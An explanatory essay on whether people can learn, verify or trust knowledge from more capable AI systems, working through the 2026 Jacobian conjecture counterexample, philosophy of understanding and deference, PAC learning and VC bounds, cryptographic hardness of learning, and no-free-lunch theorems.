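# Whether humans can learn or check what more capable AI systems know

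## What it means to absorb, check or rely on a machine's knowledge

In a growing number of fields, AI systems give correct answers that no person had found, sometimes through steps no person has followed. What people can do with such answers is partly a mathematical question. Learning theory, a branch of computer science, is the study of how many examples and how much computing a learner needs to pick up a rule. Complexity theory covers, among other things, when someone with little computing power can check a claim from someone with far more, without redoing the work. Philosophers study what it takes to understand something and when to defer to an expert. A case from July 2026 shows why it helps to distinguish between learning something, confirming it and taking it on trust.

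### The Jacobian counterexample

The case concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Every such map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from its derivatives. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two inputs that are very close together to the same output. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map with this property must also have a polynomial inverse, which would mean that no two inputs share an output. The conjecture that it must is known as the Jacobian conjecture.

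Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, refuted it with a map in three variables that he found using the company's model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the map as

$$f_1 = (1+xy)^3z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$
$$f_2 = y + 3x(1+xy)^2z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$
$$f_3 = 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

Anyone who can handle fractions can do half of the check. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). It sends (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point: xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, the first component is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two components are zero. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives this output, so the map has no inverse. The other half is to work out the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. That takes longer, but it is routine algebra, and *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture*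 (2026) notes that a person can do all of it by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed the result in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated 20 July, using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step.

Finding the map was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a determinant built from polynomials of this size would normally have terms up to degree 18. Roughly 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, but three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. He thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

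Understanding the map took longer than checking it. Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and when the map reached him by email, he could not see how anyone had found it. By September he had a way to derive it without AI, described in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026). A former student had remarked that the map's last component splits into two factors, which no component of an invertible map can do. So van den Essen started from a simple polynomial that splits, x + x²y + x³z, let the other two components contain z only to the first power, and solved for the missing pieces one coefficient at a time. The result was Alpöge's map, up to a rescaling of the variables. He took the simplest option at each step, but simple options are easier to pick when the answer is already known. The note shows that he can now construct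 the map himself, though not that he would have found it unaided.

Tao found a different way to understand the example. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. In reverse, a cubic with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes with the linear factor. The three colliding inputs come from these three ways of splitting it. Tao still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step, which turns the setting into ordinary three-dimensional space. He had checked all of the example and absorbed most of it, with some help from a chatbot, as he disclosed.

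### Three things a user can do with an answer

People absorb a machine's knowledge when they learn it well enough to use it on new cases without the machine. They check a claim when they gain justified confidence that it is true, whether or not they understand why. They rely on a system when they accept its claim because of its track record. People can do any one of these without doing the other two.

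We can test whether a person has absorbed knowledge by what they can then do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of engines they have never seen before and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Feeling that you understand is a poor test. Many people believe they know how pedalling drives a bicycle forward, but get it wrong when they try to explain it. A person can also absorb and use a false theory. A medieval student who mastered Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, could work out roughly where Mars would be on a night that no table covered.

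A person can check a result with almost no understanding of it. A clerk can add up an invoice again and confirm the total without knowing what the firm bought or why. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, give the mathematical example of a "cap set" of 512 points that researchers found with a language model, where the previous record was 496. The points lie in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each axis, and no three of them may lie on a line. For any two points, only one other point in the grid would complete a line, so checking the set means confirming, for each of its 130,816 pairs, that this third point is not in it. This takes a computer a fraction of a second and would take a person months, but neither method requires knowing how the points were found.

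A proof checker can also correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone mistakenly allows zero when entering the theorem into the checker, then 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ is a counterexample, and the checker will certify a disproof of the statement as entered, even though the actual theorem is true.

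People can rely on a machine's answer without understanding how it was reached or checking it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the pocket calculator as an everyday example, and counts reliance on a technology as legitimate when the user understands well enough what it does and what it cannot do. Many people who use the square-root key couldn't work out the root by hand, and they don't square the answer to check it.

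*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the track-record argument for relying on AI, which holds that if a system reliably outperforms you, you do best to replace your judgment with its verdict, because mixing in your own weaker reasons lowers your accuracy. Suppose a system is right on 95 percent of yes-or-no questions and its user on 70 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32 percent of questions, and the system will be right in about 89 percent of those disagreements. A user who sometimes sides with their own hunch will therefore be less accurate than one who always defers, unless they have some way to tell when the hunch is better.

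Lange thinks users often have reason not to defer to an AI system. They may know a fact that the system never took into account, and the system tends to lack the hesitations and visible slips that warn people off a human expert. So he would have people defer by default but hold back in four situations: the claim lies outside the field where people have validated the system, the system shows bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly missed. This is sensible but demanding, because users have to keep checking the system even when they can't check the claim. The conditions also leave a gap for kinds of questions that nobody can score, because a track record consists of past answers that somebody scored. Users who defer on those questions are betting that the system's skill elsewhere carries over.

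A computer check is hard to classify as either checking or relying. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map by having a computer work through 1,834 graphs, which took over a month. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians now knew the theorem only as they know the result of an experiment, because they had to assume that the program was reliable. Tyler Burge disagreed, arguing that the program carried out steps the mathematicians understood, so trusting it was more like trusting one's own memory of having proved a lemma. Duede and Davey side with Burge, and contrast that program with a mathematical genius whose reasoning nobody can follow. A long run of correct theorems gives good inductive grounds for believing the genius, but on their view it doesn't give mathematical knowledge, and a language model is in the same position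 as the genius.

Opacity, the property that matters here, is relative to a person. *Grounds for trust* (2019) takes up a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a process is opaque to someone who does not know all the elements of it that bear on whether to believe the result. A proof checker can be clear to its users even if the model that wrote the proof is opaque to everyone. Duede and Davey argue that running such a checker over a model's proof therefore yields real knowledge of the theorem, even if the proof is too long to read. That seems right, though one must still trust the checker, which is a smaller and better understood program than the model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof language Lean certified a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis in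 this way within about a day. Whether this is enough depends on what one wanted. For Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner quoted in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the goal of mathematical research is human understanding, which a certificate alone doesn't supply.

### Where a machine's advantage comes from

How hard it is to absorb what a machine knows depends on why the machine is ahead. It may do more computation than a person can, draw on more data, or use concepts that people lack.

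Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had an advantage in computation. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that the program did some of the same things its programmers tried to do at the board, such as considering how the game might go, but much faster and more accurately. The programmers knew the method and would still have lost to the program. More teaching would hardly have helped them, because they lacked the time to apply the method as fully. In a case like this, a person can learn individual results, or a shortcut if there is one.

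When the obstacle is data, the person has not seen enough cases. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent years recording the positions of the planets and never found the law behind them, which Johannes Kepler later drew from the same records. The same page gives the example of an AI system that must predict each new entry in Brahe's journal, with the argument that training would strengthen whatever parts of the system captured how Mars really moves. The example is presented as fanciful, and a footnote mentions models that trained on orbits and then failed to apply Newton's mechanics, so good predictions don't guarantee that there is a neat law inside the system. How easily a person can learn the pattern depends heavily on whether it has a short form. If it does, one person can extract it and tell everyone else, as Kepler did for readers who had not spent years at the instruments. A pattern made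 up of thousands of faint correlations in X-ray images may have no short form, and a doctor who wanted to absorb it would need something like the machine's supply of images and the memory to hold what they have in common.

A learner can have plenty of time and examples and still miss the rule because they lack a concept. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a chess position in which most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but the program AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Four grandmasters got better at finding such moves after studying the program's choices. The need for new concepts also bears on a dispute among philosophers about whether one person can pass on understanding just by telling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports both the view that telling passes on knowledge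 far more easily than understanding, and the reply that understanding passes just as well when the listener already has the right concepts. A listener needs more of these concepts to understand AlphaZero's plan than to understand "The train leaves at 4:15."

Real cases mix these sources. Van den Essen and Tao could both explain nearly all of the Jacobian map with long-established mathematics, even though it had looked like the product of some alien insight. That suggests the model's advantage came from search, or from combining familiar ideas, more than from a concept that mathematicians lacked. This is probably also why they could understand the example within days or weeks.

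### The parts of the theory

Learning theory reduces all this to a few parts. Imagine someone learning to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. Each mushroom is a **case**, and ten yes-or-no features describe it: whether it has a ring on the stem, whether the gills are white, and so on. Ten features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of mushroom. The **label** is the answer, "poisonous" or "edible". A **concept** is a rule that sorts cases into those that fit and those that don't, so here it settles the label of every kind. (The word is narrower in this sense than in Schut and colleagues, who mean by it any unit of knowledge.)

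There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts for these mushrooms, a number with 309 digits, so nobody can consider them all. The rules a learner can consider make up the learner's **hypothesis class**. A cautious beginner might consider only rules like "poisonous if it has a ring and white gills", in which each feature must be present, must be absent, or doesn't matter. That leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. The learner's **error rate** is the share of new mushrooms, from the same woods as the old ones, that the chosen rule mislabels. A rule that mislabels only a very rare species has a low error rate, even though that mistake could poison someone.

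Now suppose that a mushroom is poisonous exactly when it has an odd number of the ten features. If all kinds are equally common, each of the beginner's 59,049 rules misclassifies half of them, to within a tenth of a percentage point. Seeing more mushrooms will not help. But the true rule fits in one short sentence, and a beginner who hears it can apply it to the next mushroom by counting features. In the theory, a concept is missing when the right rule lies outside the hypothesis class, however simple that rule may be.

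A **teacher** knows the concept and chooses which examples to show, whereas a learner alone has to use whatever examples turn up. The learner is **bounded**, which means limited in memory, computing time and number of examples. With thirty features instead of ten, there are more than a billion kinds of mushroom, and looking at one per second nonstop would take 34 years. A bounded learner therefore needs a rule much shorter than a full list of the kinds, and a way to find that rule from a tiny fraction of the cases.

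Checking involves a **prover**, the stronger party, who argues for a claim, and a **verifier**, the weaker party, who tests the argument. Like a learner, the verifier is bounded, but it doesn't have to trust the prover or end up understanding the subject any better. A teacher succeeds when the learner gets new cases right, while a prover only has to get the verifier to accept one claim. A good procedure makes that easy for true claims and very hard for false ones. Often the prover supplies a certificate, which is extra data that makes the claim easier to check. Alpöge's three points are a certificate, because a verifier given only the formulas could confirm the determinant but would still have to search for two inputs that give the same output.

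Any system that knows more than its users raises the questions of what a person with limited capacity can be taught and what that person can confirm without being taught.

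## How many examples and how much computation learning takes

The beginner with the mushrooms has to decide how many to look at before trusting a rule. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined successful learning in a way that makes this number possible to calculate. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the four decades of work that followed. Most of it concerns whether a learner who has seen enough examples can work out the rule in a reasonable time. Often the examples leave only one good rule, but nobody has a feasible way to find it.

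### Valiant's definition

In Valiant's setting the mushrooms turn up at random, independently of one another, with frequencies D that the learner doesn't know. A true rule c, from a class that the learner does know, fixes each label. After m labelled mushrooms the learner settles on a rule h. Its error is the chance that it mislabels the next mushroom:

$$\text{error}(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq c(x)\,]$$

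A method PAC-learns the class ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it produces a rule whose error is at most ε. This must hold for every rule c in the class, every distribution D, and every choice of small positive numbers ε and δ. The method is efficient if the number of examples and the running time it needs are polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features.

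The learner has to be allowed some error, because a very rare species may never turn up. No method can promise success on every walk either, because an unlucky beginner may meet the same common mushroom every time. The method must work for every D, which is a strict requirement, but the guarantee holds only in the woods where the beginner learned. In Servedio's comparison, an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest.

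### How many examples are enough

Suppose the learner can consider a finite number |H| of rules, the true one among them, and picks any rule that fits all the examples. Call a rule bad if its error is above ε. The learner can fail only if some bad rule happens to fit everything seen so far, and the chance of that is easy to bound:

1. A bad rule labels one random mushroom correctly with probability less than 1 − ε.
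2. The mushrooms are independent, so it labels all m correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all m is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. With ε = 0.01, a learner who considers twice as many rules needs just 69 more examples. Improving accuracy takes more, since halving ε doubles the total number of examples.

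The formula gives 1,399 mushrooms for the beginner's 59,049 rules, with 95 percent confidence that the error is at most 1 percent. With thirty features, and so about a billion kinds of mushroom, it gives only 3,596.

For rules of this sort, Servedio describes a quick way to find one that fits the examples. The method starts with an impossible rule, which requires every feature to be both present and absent. For each poisonous mushroom in the examples, it removes the conditions that the mushroom doesn't meet. It removes only what it must, so its rule is never looser than the true one, and its only mistakes are labeling poisonous mushrooms edible. A PAC guarantee limits how often the learner is wrong, but not which kind of mistake it makes.

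Now take a richer class: all rules that someone can write down in 1,000 binary digits, the space that a sentence of 125 characters takes up on a computer. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and

$$m \ge \frac{1}{0.01}\left(1000\ln 2 + \ln 20\right) \approx 100 \times (693.1 + 3.0) \approx 69{,}600$$

So about 69,600 random examples suffice, which is few for such a large class. But a person who studied one labelled example a minute for eight hours a day would need 145 days to get through them.

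A person who can see only 300 cases gets no guarantee for this class, because the formula gives an error above 100 percent. If they accept an error of 10 percent, 300 examples are enough for rules up to 38 binary digits long, which is less than five characters of text. At 1 percent, 300 examples are just enough to test a single rule fixed in advance, and too few to choose between two.

They may still succeed, because the formula gives a number of examples that is enough for a learner who has no preference among the rules that fit. A person who can first narrow the field to a million rules that include the true one needs only 169 examples for an error of 10 percent. With a few hundred examples, success depends almost entirely on how small that set of rules is and whether it contains the true one.

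### Why a richer class needs more

Counting the rules in a class doesn't always show how hard the class is to learn. The class "poisonous if the cap is wider than t centimetres" contains infinitely many rules, one for every number t, yet it is easy to learn. The mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a better measure, the VC dimension. A class **shatters** a set of cases if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling those cases. The **VC dimension** d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

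The cap-width class has dimension 1 because its rules can label any one mushroom either way, but none of them labels the narrower of two caps poisonous and the wider one edible. The class of rules of the form "poisonous if the width lies between a and b" has dimension 2. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) gives two more examples. Rules that draw a flat boundary through a space of n measurements have dimension n + 1, and rules that mark off any convex region have infinite dimension. In the plane, for instance, one can put any number of points on a circle, and the polygon with any chosen subset as its corners leaves out the rest. A finite class H has dimension at most log₂|H|, because shattering d cases requires 2ᵈ different rules, so the class of 1,000-digit rules has dimension at most 1,000.

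Skalse also gives the general bounds. Any learner who always picks a rule that fits the examples succeeds with

$$m \ge k\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where k is a constant that is the same for every class. In the other direction, for small δ, every method needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples for some rule and some D. If d is infinite, no number is enough for all of them.

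The lower bound holds because a learner can see many examples and still learn nothing about the cases they haven't seen. Suppose the class shatters 1,000 equally common kinds of mushroom. Someone who has seen 300 of them has learned nothing about the other 700, because for every way of labelling those 700 there is a rule that also fits the 300. If coin tosses had set the labels, any learner would get half of the unseen kinds wrong on average, for an error of 35 percent. If most of the shattered kinds are rare, the learner needs even more examples to meet them, which is where the factor 1/ε comes from. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is about 3,100 examples. A person with a few hundred therefore can't meet the standard for every class of 1,000-digit rules, whatever method they use.

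Learning takes more examples when the labels are imperfect. If no rule in the class fits the data exactly, Skalse's bounds on the number of examples needed to get within ε of the best available rule grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving ε takes four times as many examples.

The lower bound can also overstate how many examples a learner needs. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Samplability Makes Learning Easier*, point out that the standard definition of learning includes distributions so intricate that no efficient process could produce an example from them. They constructed a class that has exponentially large VC dimension but is easy to learn when an efficient process generates the cases. The class is hard to learn only because of a large set of cases, and an efficient process can produce hardly any of these beyond a limited number that it has in effect memorised. The learner can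 therefore do well by memorising the labels of the cases that turn up. If the world contains no intractable processes, a large VC dimension doesn't prove that a subject is too hard to learn.

### Enough data without a feasible method

The bounds so far cover only the number of examples. They assume that the learner can find a rule that fits them. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules (about 10³⁰¹) in turn would take far too long, since a computer that had tested a billion billion rules a second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 10³⁶. The learner needs a faster method, such as the striking-out method, and not every class of rules has one.

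A small change to a learning problem can remove the shortcut that makes it quick to solve. Suppose a mushroom is poisonous when it has an odd number of certain features, and the learner must find out which of thirty features count. About 2,400 examples suffice, because each one gives a linear equation and a laptop can solve the system immediately. But if someone has flipped a fixed share of the labels at random, Servedio reports, nobody knows an efficient method. The best known method takes time nearly exponential in the number of features.

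The form in which a learner must express the answer also affects how hard learning is. Some rules have the form "poisonous if A, or B, or C", where A, B and C are each a list of requirements like the beginner's. Jeremy Kun works through the standard proof that finding such a rule can be as hard as colouring a network with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. In the proof, each point has its own feature. Each point also has a poisonous mushroom that lacks only that feature, and each link has an edible mushroom that lacks only the two features at its ends. If the network has a valid colouring, a rule with one part per colour fits all these mushrooms. The "red" part requires the features of every point that is not red, so a mushroom that lacks only a red point's feature meets it. A mushroom that lacks the features of two linked points fails all three parts, because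 those points have different colours. Conversely, any three-part rule that fits the mushrooms yields a valid colouring. Nobody has a fast method for colouring large networks in general, and most computer scientists think there is none.

The obstacle disappears if the learner may write the rule in another form, as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each saying "this feature or that one or that one". With thirty features there are at most 36,050 such conditions, and the striking-out method works on them. However, this form takes more examples. By the finite-class formula, about 10,200 examples suffice for three-part rules, and about 2.5 million for the richer class. More data can replace computation here, which favours a machine over a person who will see a few hundred cases.

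### Learning to decrypt from examples

One could hope that some other form always rescues the learner. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that this is not so if certain ciphers are secure. In a public-key cipher anyone can encrypt a message, but only someone with a secret can decrypt it. In the version that Servedio presents, the owner picks two large primes p and q, each leaving a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and publishes their product N. To encrypt a number x, the sender cubes it and keeps the remainder after division by N. To decrypt, the owner raises the result to the power

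$$d = \frac{2(p-1)(q-1)+1}{3}$$

and again keeps the remainder. With p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55 and d is 27. The message 2 becomes 8, the message 7 becomes 13, and 8²⁷ leaves a remainder of 2, as it should.

An eavesdropper who wants to learn the decryption rule can make as many examples as she likes by encrypting messages of her choice and listing each encrypted message with its original, such as 8 with 2 and 13 with 7. An efficient method for PAC-learning decryption rules would let her use these examples to read nearly all the owner's mail. (To fit the yes-or-no setting, she learns one binary digit of the message at a time.) So if the cipher is secure, no such method exists. This holds whatever form her rule takes, as long as she can apply it efficiently.

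She has enough information to work out the rule, in principle, before seeing any example, because the published N has only one pair of prime factors, p and q, and these determine d. But she has no feasible way to compute p and q from N.

Kearns and Valiant showed that even fairly simple rules can be hard to learn in this way. They did so by including part of the decryption work in each example. Alongside the encrypted number y, each example now contains y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all reduced to remainders. Anyone can compute these from y, so they don't help an eavesdropper, but they make decryption much simpler for someone who knows the secret. In the small example, 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, so the owner only has to multiply y¹⁶, y⁸, y² and y. Logical formulas of modest size can do this, so Kearns and Valiant concluded that even such formulas are infeasible to learn. They got the same result for finite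 automata, which are machines that read a string of symbols while keeping only a fixed amount of memory.

Someone who watches a more capable system give right answers may therefore be unable to work out its rule from any feasible number of them, even when the rule is short and would take a minute to apply once stated. In a case like this, more practice won't solve the problem, and someone has to tell the learner p and q.

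### The assumptions after the results of 2026

All these hardness results rest on unproved assumptions, and Servedio explains why they must. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then a learner could quickly find a rule that fits its examples in any reasonable class of rules. An unconditional proof that learning is hard would therefore show that P does not equal NP, settling the most famous open problem in computer science. The assumptions differ in strength, and developments in 2026 affected them differently.

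| Assumption | What it makes hard to learn | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring, or taking cube roots modulo N, is infeasible | Logical formulas of modest size, finite automata | No fast method public for ordinary computers; fails on quantum computers |
| One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | The class of all rules that small circuits compute | Open, with no public refutation |
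| Certain short-vector problems on general lattices are hard | Rules that combine many flat boundaries | Stands, with somewhat better support |
| Random logical formulas of certain types are hard to refute | "Or" rules with slightly more than log n parts | Stands |
| NP differs from RP (roughly, randomness doesn't make NP problems easy) | Three-part rules, if the learner must write them as such | Open |
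| Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Small decision trees, if the learner must write them as "or" rules | False |

Factoring has had a busy year. It was never safe against quantum computers, as Quanta Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, a Speed Boost for Quantum Factoring* (2023) recalls: the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast quantum method in the 1990s, for machines that did not yet exist at the necessary size. On ordinary computers, the running time of the best methods has the form

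$$L_N[a,c] = e^{(c+o(1))(\ln N)^a(\ln\ln N)^{1-a}}$$

where a = 0 would be polynomial in the number of digits and a = 1 fully exponential. In November 2026 Google's AI system Cogentic improved the best proven guarantee from L[1/2, 1], which dated from 1992, to L[1/3, 105], according to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026). This is real progress on what mathematicians can prove, but it leaves the assumption where it was. Factorers already used a method, the number field sieve, that seems to achieve an exponent of 1/3 without a full proof, and any exponent above zero is still far from polynomial. The constant 105 also means that, leaving aside lower-order terms, the new guarantee beats the old one only for numbers with tens of trillions of binary digits.

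The factoring records of 2026 also came from the sieve. In September, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a challenge number of about 862 binary digits. He used AI coding agents and roughly 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, but no new algorithm, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). An Anthropic engineer then factored an 896-digit binary number with help from Claude. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) notes that this did not significantly speed up the method itself or endanger the keys of 2,048 binary digits in common use.

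The laboratories' unpublished results are harder to assess. In a joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems but said that the official standards meant to withstand quantum computers are unaffected. That leaves the older systems, some of which rest on factoring and others on elliptic curves, a different problem. Two days before the statement, Google and Mozilla announced a move away from one elliptic-curve standard, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A rumour that a laboratory can factor in polynomial time is unconfirmed, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson struck out his own comment about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption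 intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Kearns and Valiant's argument is still valid, but anyone who relies on its factoring premise should be less confident in that premise than a year ago.

Lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, give a second route to the same kind of result. The learning result in the table uses unstructured lattices, meaning those without extra algebraic structure. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on structured lattices much faster than earlier methods, in the limit of very large sizes. The cryptographers who reviewed the work, quoted by thezvi, reported no better attack by ordinary computers, and no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices. Other papers in the same release strengthened the case that unstructured lattices are secure.

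The Exponential Time Hypothesis has been refuted. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be made true, takes exponential time in the worst case. On 26 October OpenAI published an AI-found algorithm that is faster than this. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a proof in the language Lean confirms a slightly weaker bound on the running time, which still refutes the hypothesis. The algorithm uses no randomness, so it also refutes the randomised version. A 2023 lower bound on learning small decision trees, which Servedio cites, assumed the hypothesis and is therefore no longer established. Nobody has shown that such trees are easy to learn in the required form, so that case is open again. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains unsettled and the other rows of the table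 are unaffected.

In 2014 three researchers used a new assumption about random logical problems to show that several classes are hard to learn. Others soon refuted the assumption, but later work reached much the same conclusions from weaker and more standard ones. Breaking a cipher would probably have a similarly limited effect, because any one-way function is enough to make the class of all small circuits hard to learn. Blanc and colleagues cite a 1993 result that if no one-way functions existed, every class would be learnable on average when efficient processes generate both the cases and the rules.

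### Where the bounds stop

Both kinds of bound describe worst cases. Skalse applies the VC bounds to neural networks and gets a number of examples far larger than the networks need in practice. Adding parameters raises the bound further, even though it usually improves performance. The theorems still hold for neural networks, because one can construct rules that a network could represent but would need enormous amounts of data to learn, though such rules seldom come up. People who learn from a few hundred cases presumably also benefit from the rarity of such rules. Nobody can state the hypothesis class for people precisely, so a figure like 69,600 is a calculation about a class of rules and doesn't measure any actual person's learning.

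The sample bounds also assume that examples arrive at random. Learning can be much easier when a helpful teacher chooses the examples, or when a person with access to a machine asks about cases of their own choosing. To find which of thirty features count in the odd-number rule, the person can ask about thirty imaginary mushrooms with one feature each. The poisonous ones are exactly those whose feature counts. But some rules remain infeasible to learn even by asking. Servedio describes work by Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showing that this is true of a cipher's decryption rule if the cipher is secure against an attacker who may request decryptions. These limits apply only to a learner who must find the rule alone, not to one who is told it, and testing a finished rule takes far less work than finding one.

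The same theorems apply to machines. A network that must learn an arbitrary rule from a class of VC dimension 1,000 needs at least as many random examples as a person does under the bound. So if a machine has learned something that people have not, the theory implies that it had more data, more computation or better starting assumptions. More data and computation are plausible explanations for a system that reads 69,600 cases in seconds. But if computing cube roots modulo N is infeasible, no machine has learned to decrypt by studying pairs of messages, and one that can decrypt must have got the factors some other way.

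## No-free-lunch theorems and the need for prior assumptions

A learner must make assumptions about unseen cases to generalize from examples. Computer scientists call these assumptions the learner's **inductive bias**, meaning whatever leads the learner to prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. Two results, both known as no-free-lunch theorems, show that no person or machine can learn without such a bias. People also cite them for much larger claims, such as that general intelligence is impossible.

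### Eight mushrooms, five of them seen

Suppose mushrooms differ only in whether they have a ring, white gills and scales, which makes eight kinds. A beginner has seen the four kinds without a ring, all edible, and the kind with only a ring, which was poisonous. There are 2³ = 8 ways to label the remaining three kinds as edible or poisonous, so eight rules fit everything the beginner has seen. The table compares two learners, one who thinks every mushroom with a ring is poisonous and one who thinks only the kind with a ring and neither of the other features is.

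| Poisonous if it has | Ring and gills | Ring and scales | All three | Correct guesses, "every ring" | Correct guesses, "ring by itself" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ring | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | 3 | 0 |
| a ring, but not all three features | poisonous | poisonous | edible | 2 | 1 |
| a ring, except with scales only | poisonous | edible | poisonous | 2 | 1 |
| a ring, except with white gills only | edible | poisonous | poisonous | 2 | 1 |
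| a ring and no scales | poisonous | edible | edible | 1 | 2 |
| a ring and no white gills | edible | poisonous | edible | 1 | 2 |
| a ring with both other features or neither | edible | edible | poisonous | 1 | 2 |
| a ring and nothing else | edible | edible | edible | 0 | 3 |
| Average | | | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two learners disagree about every remaining mushroom but get the same average. Any other set of guesses would also average 1.5, because each unseen kind is poisonous under four of the eight rules and edible under the other four.

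### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, generalised this to any number of cases. Take N kinds of mushroom, all 2ᴺ ways f of labelling them, and any learner A who has seen some of the kinds but not all. Then

$$\frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{f}\text{error on unseen kinds}(A,f)=\frac{1}{2}$$

To prove this, we can sort the labellings into groups that agree on the kinds A has seen. Within a group, A gets the same examples, so it makes the same predictions. On each unseen kind, A's prediction matches half the labellings in the group. The average error is therefore one half in every group, and so one half overall.

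The formula leaves out the kinds already seen. A beginner who remembers the five familiar mushrooms and guesses the other three gets 6.5 of the eight right on average, so memory is useful even where generalising is no better than chance.

The theorem also covers methods that nobody would use. A scientist who cross-validates holds back some of the data, tries several learning methods on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back part. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines a colleague who keeps the worst one instead. Both scientists follow a fixed procedure from data to predictions, so both count as learners, and they perform equally well on average over all possible targets. Wolpert can't imagine a scientist who would prefer the colleague's procedure, and admits that it is difficult to produce actual targets on which it does better.

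### The textbook theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove a theorem that doesn't average over possible worlds at all. Suppose a learner sees m random examples and there are more than 2m possible cases. Then there is a distribution of cases, and a rule that labels them all correctly, for which

$$\Pr\left[\text{learner's error} > \tfrac{1}{8}\right]\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{7}$$

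Another learner would succeed on the same target, if only because they had settled on the right rule before seeing anything.

The proof starts with 2m equally common cases and every possible way of labelling them. After m examples, at least half the cases are still unseen. For any unseen case v, the labellings can be paired so that partners differ only on v. The learner sees the same examples under both partners and makes the same prediction for v, which is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is therefore wrong on half the unseen cases. Since these are at least half of all cases, the overall error averages at least 1/4, so at least one labelling, the hard target, must produce an error of at least 1/4.

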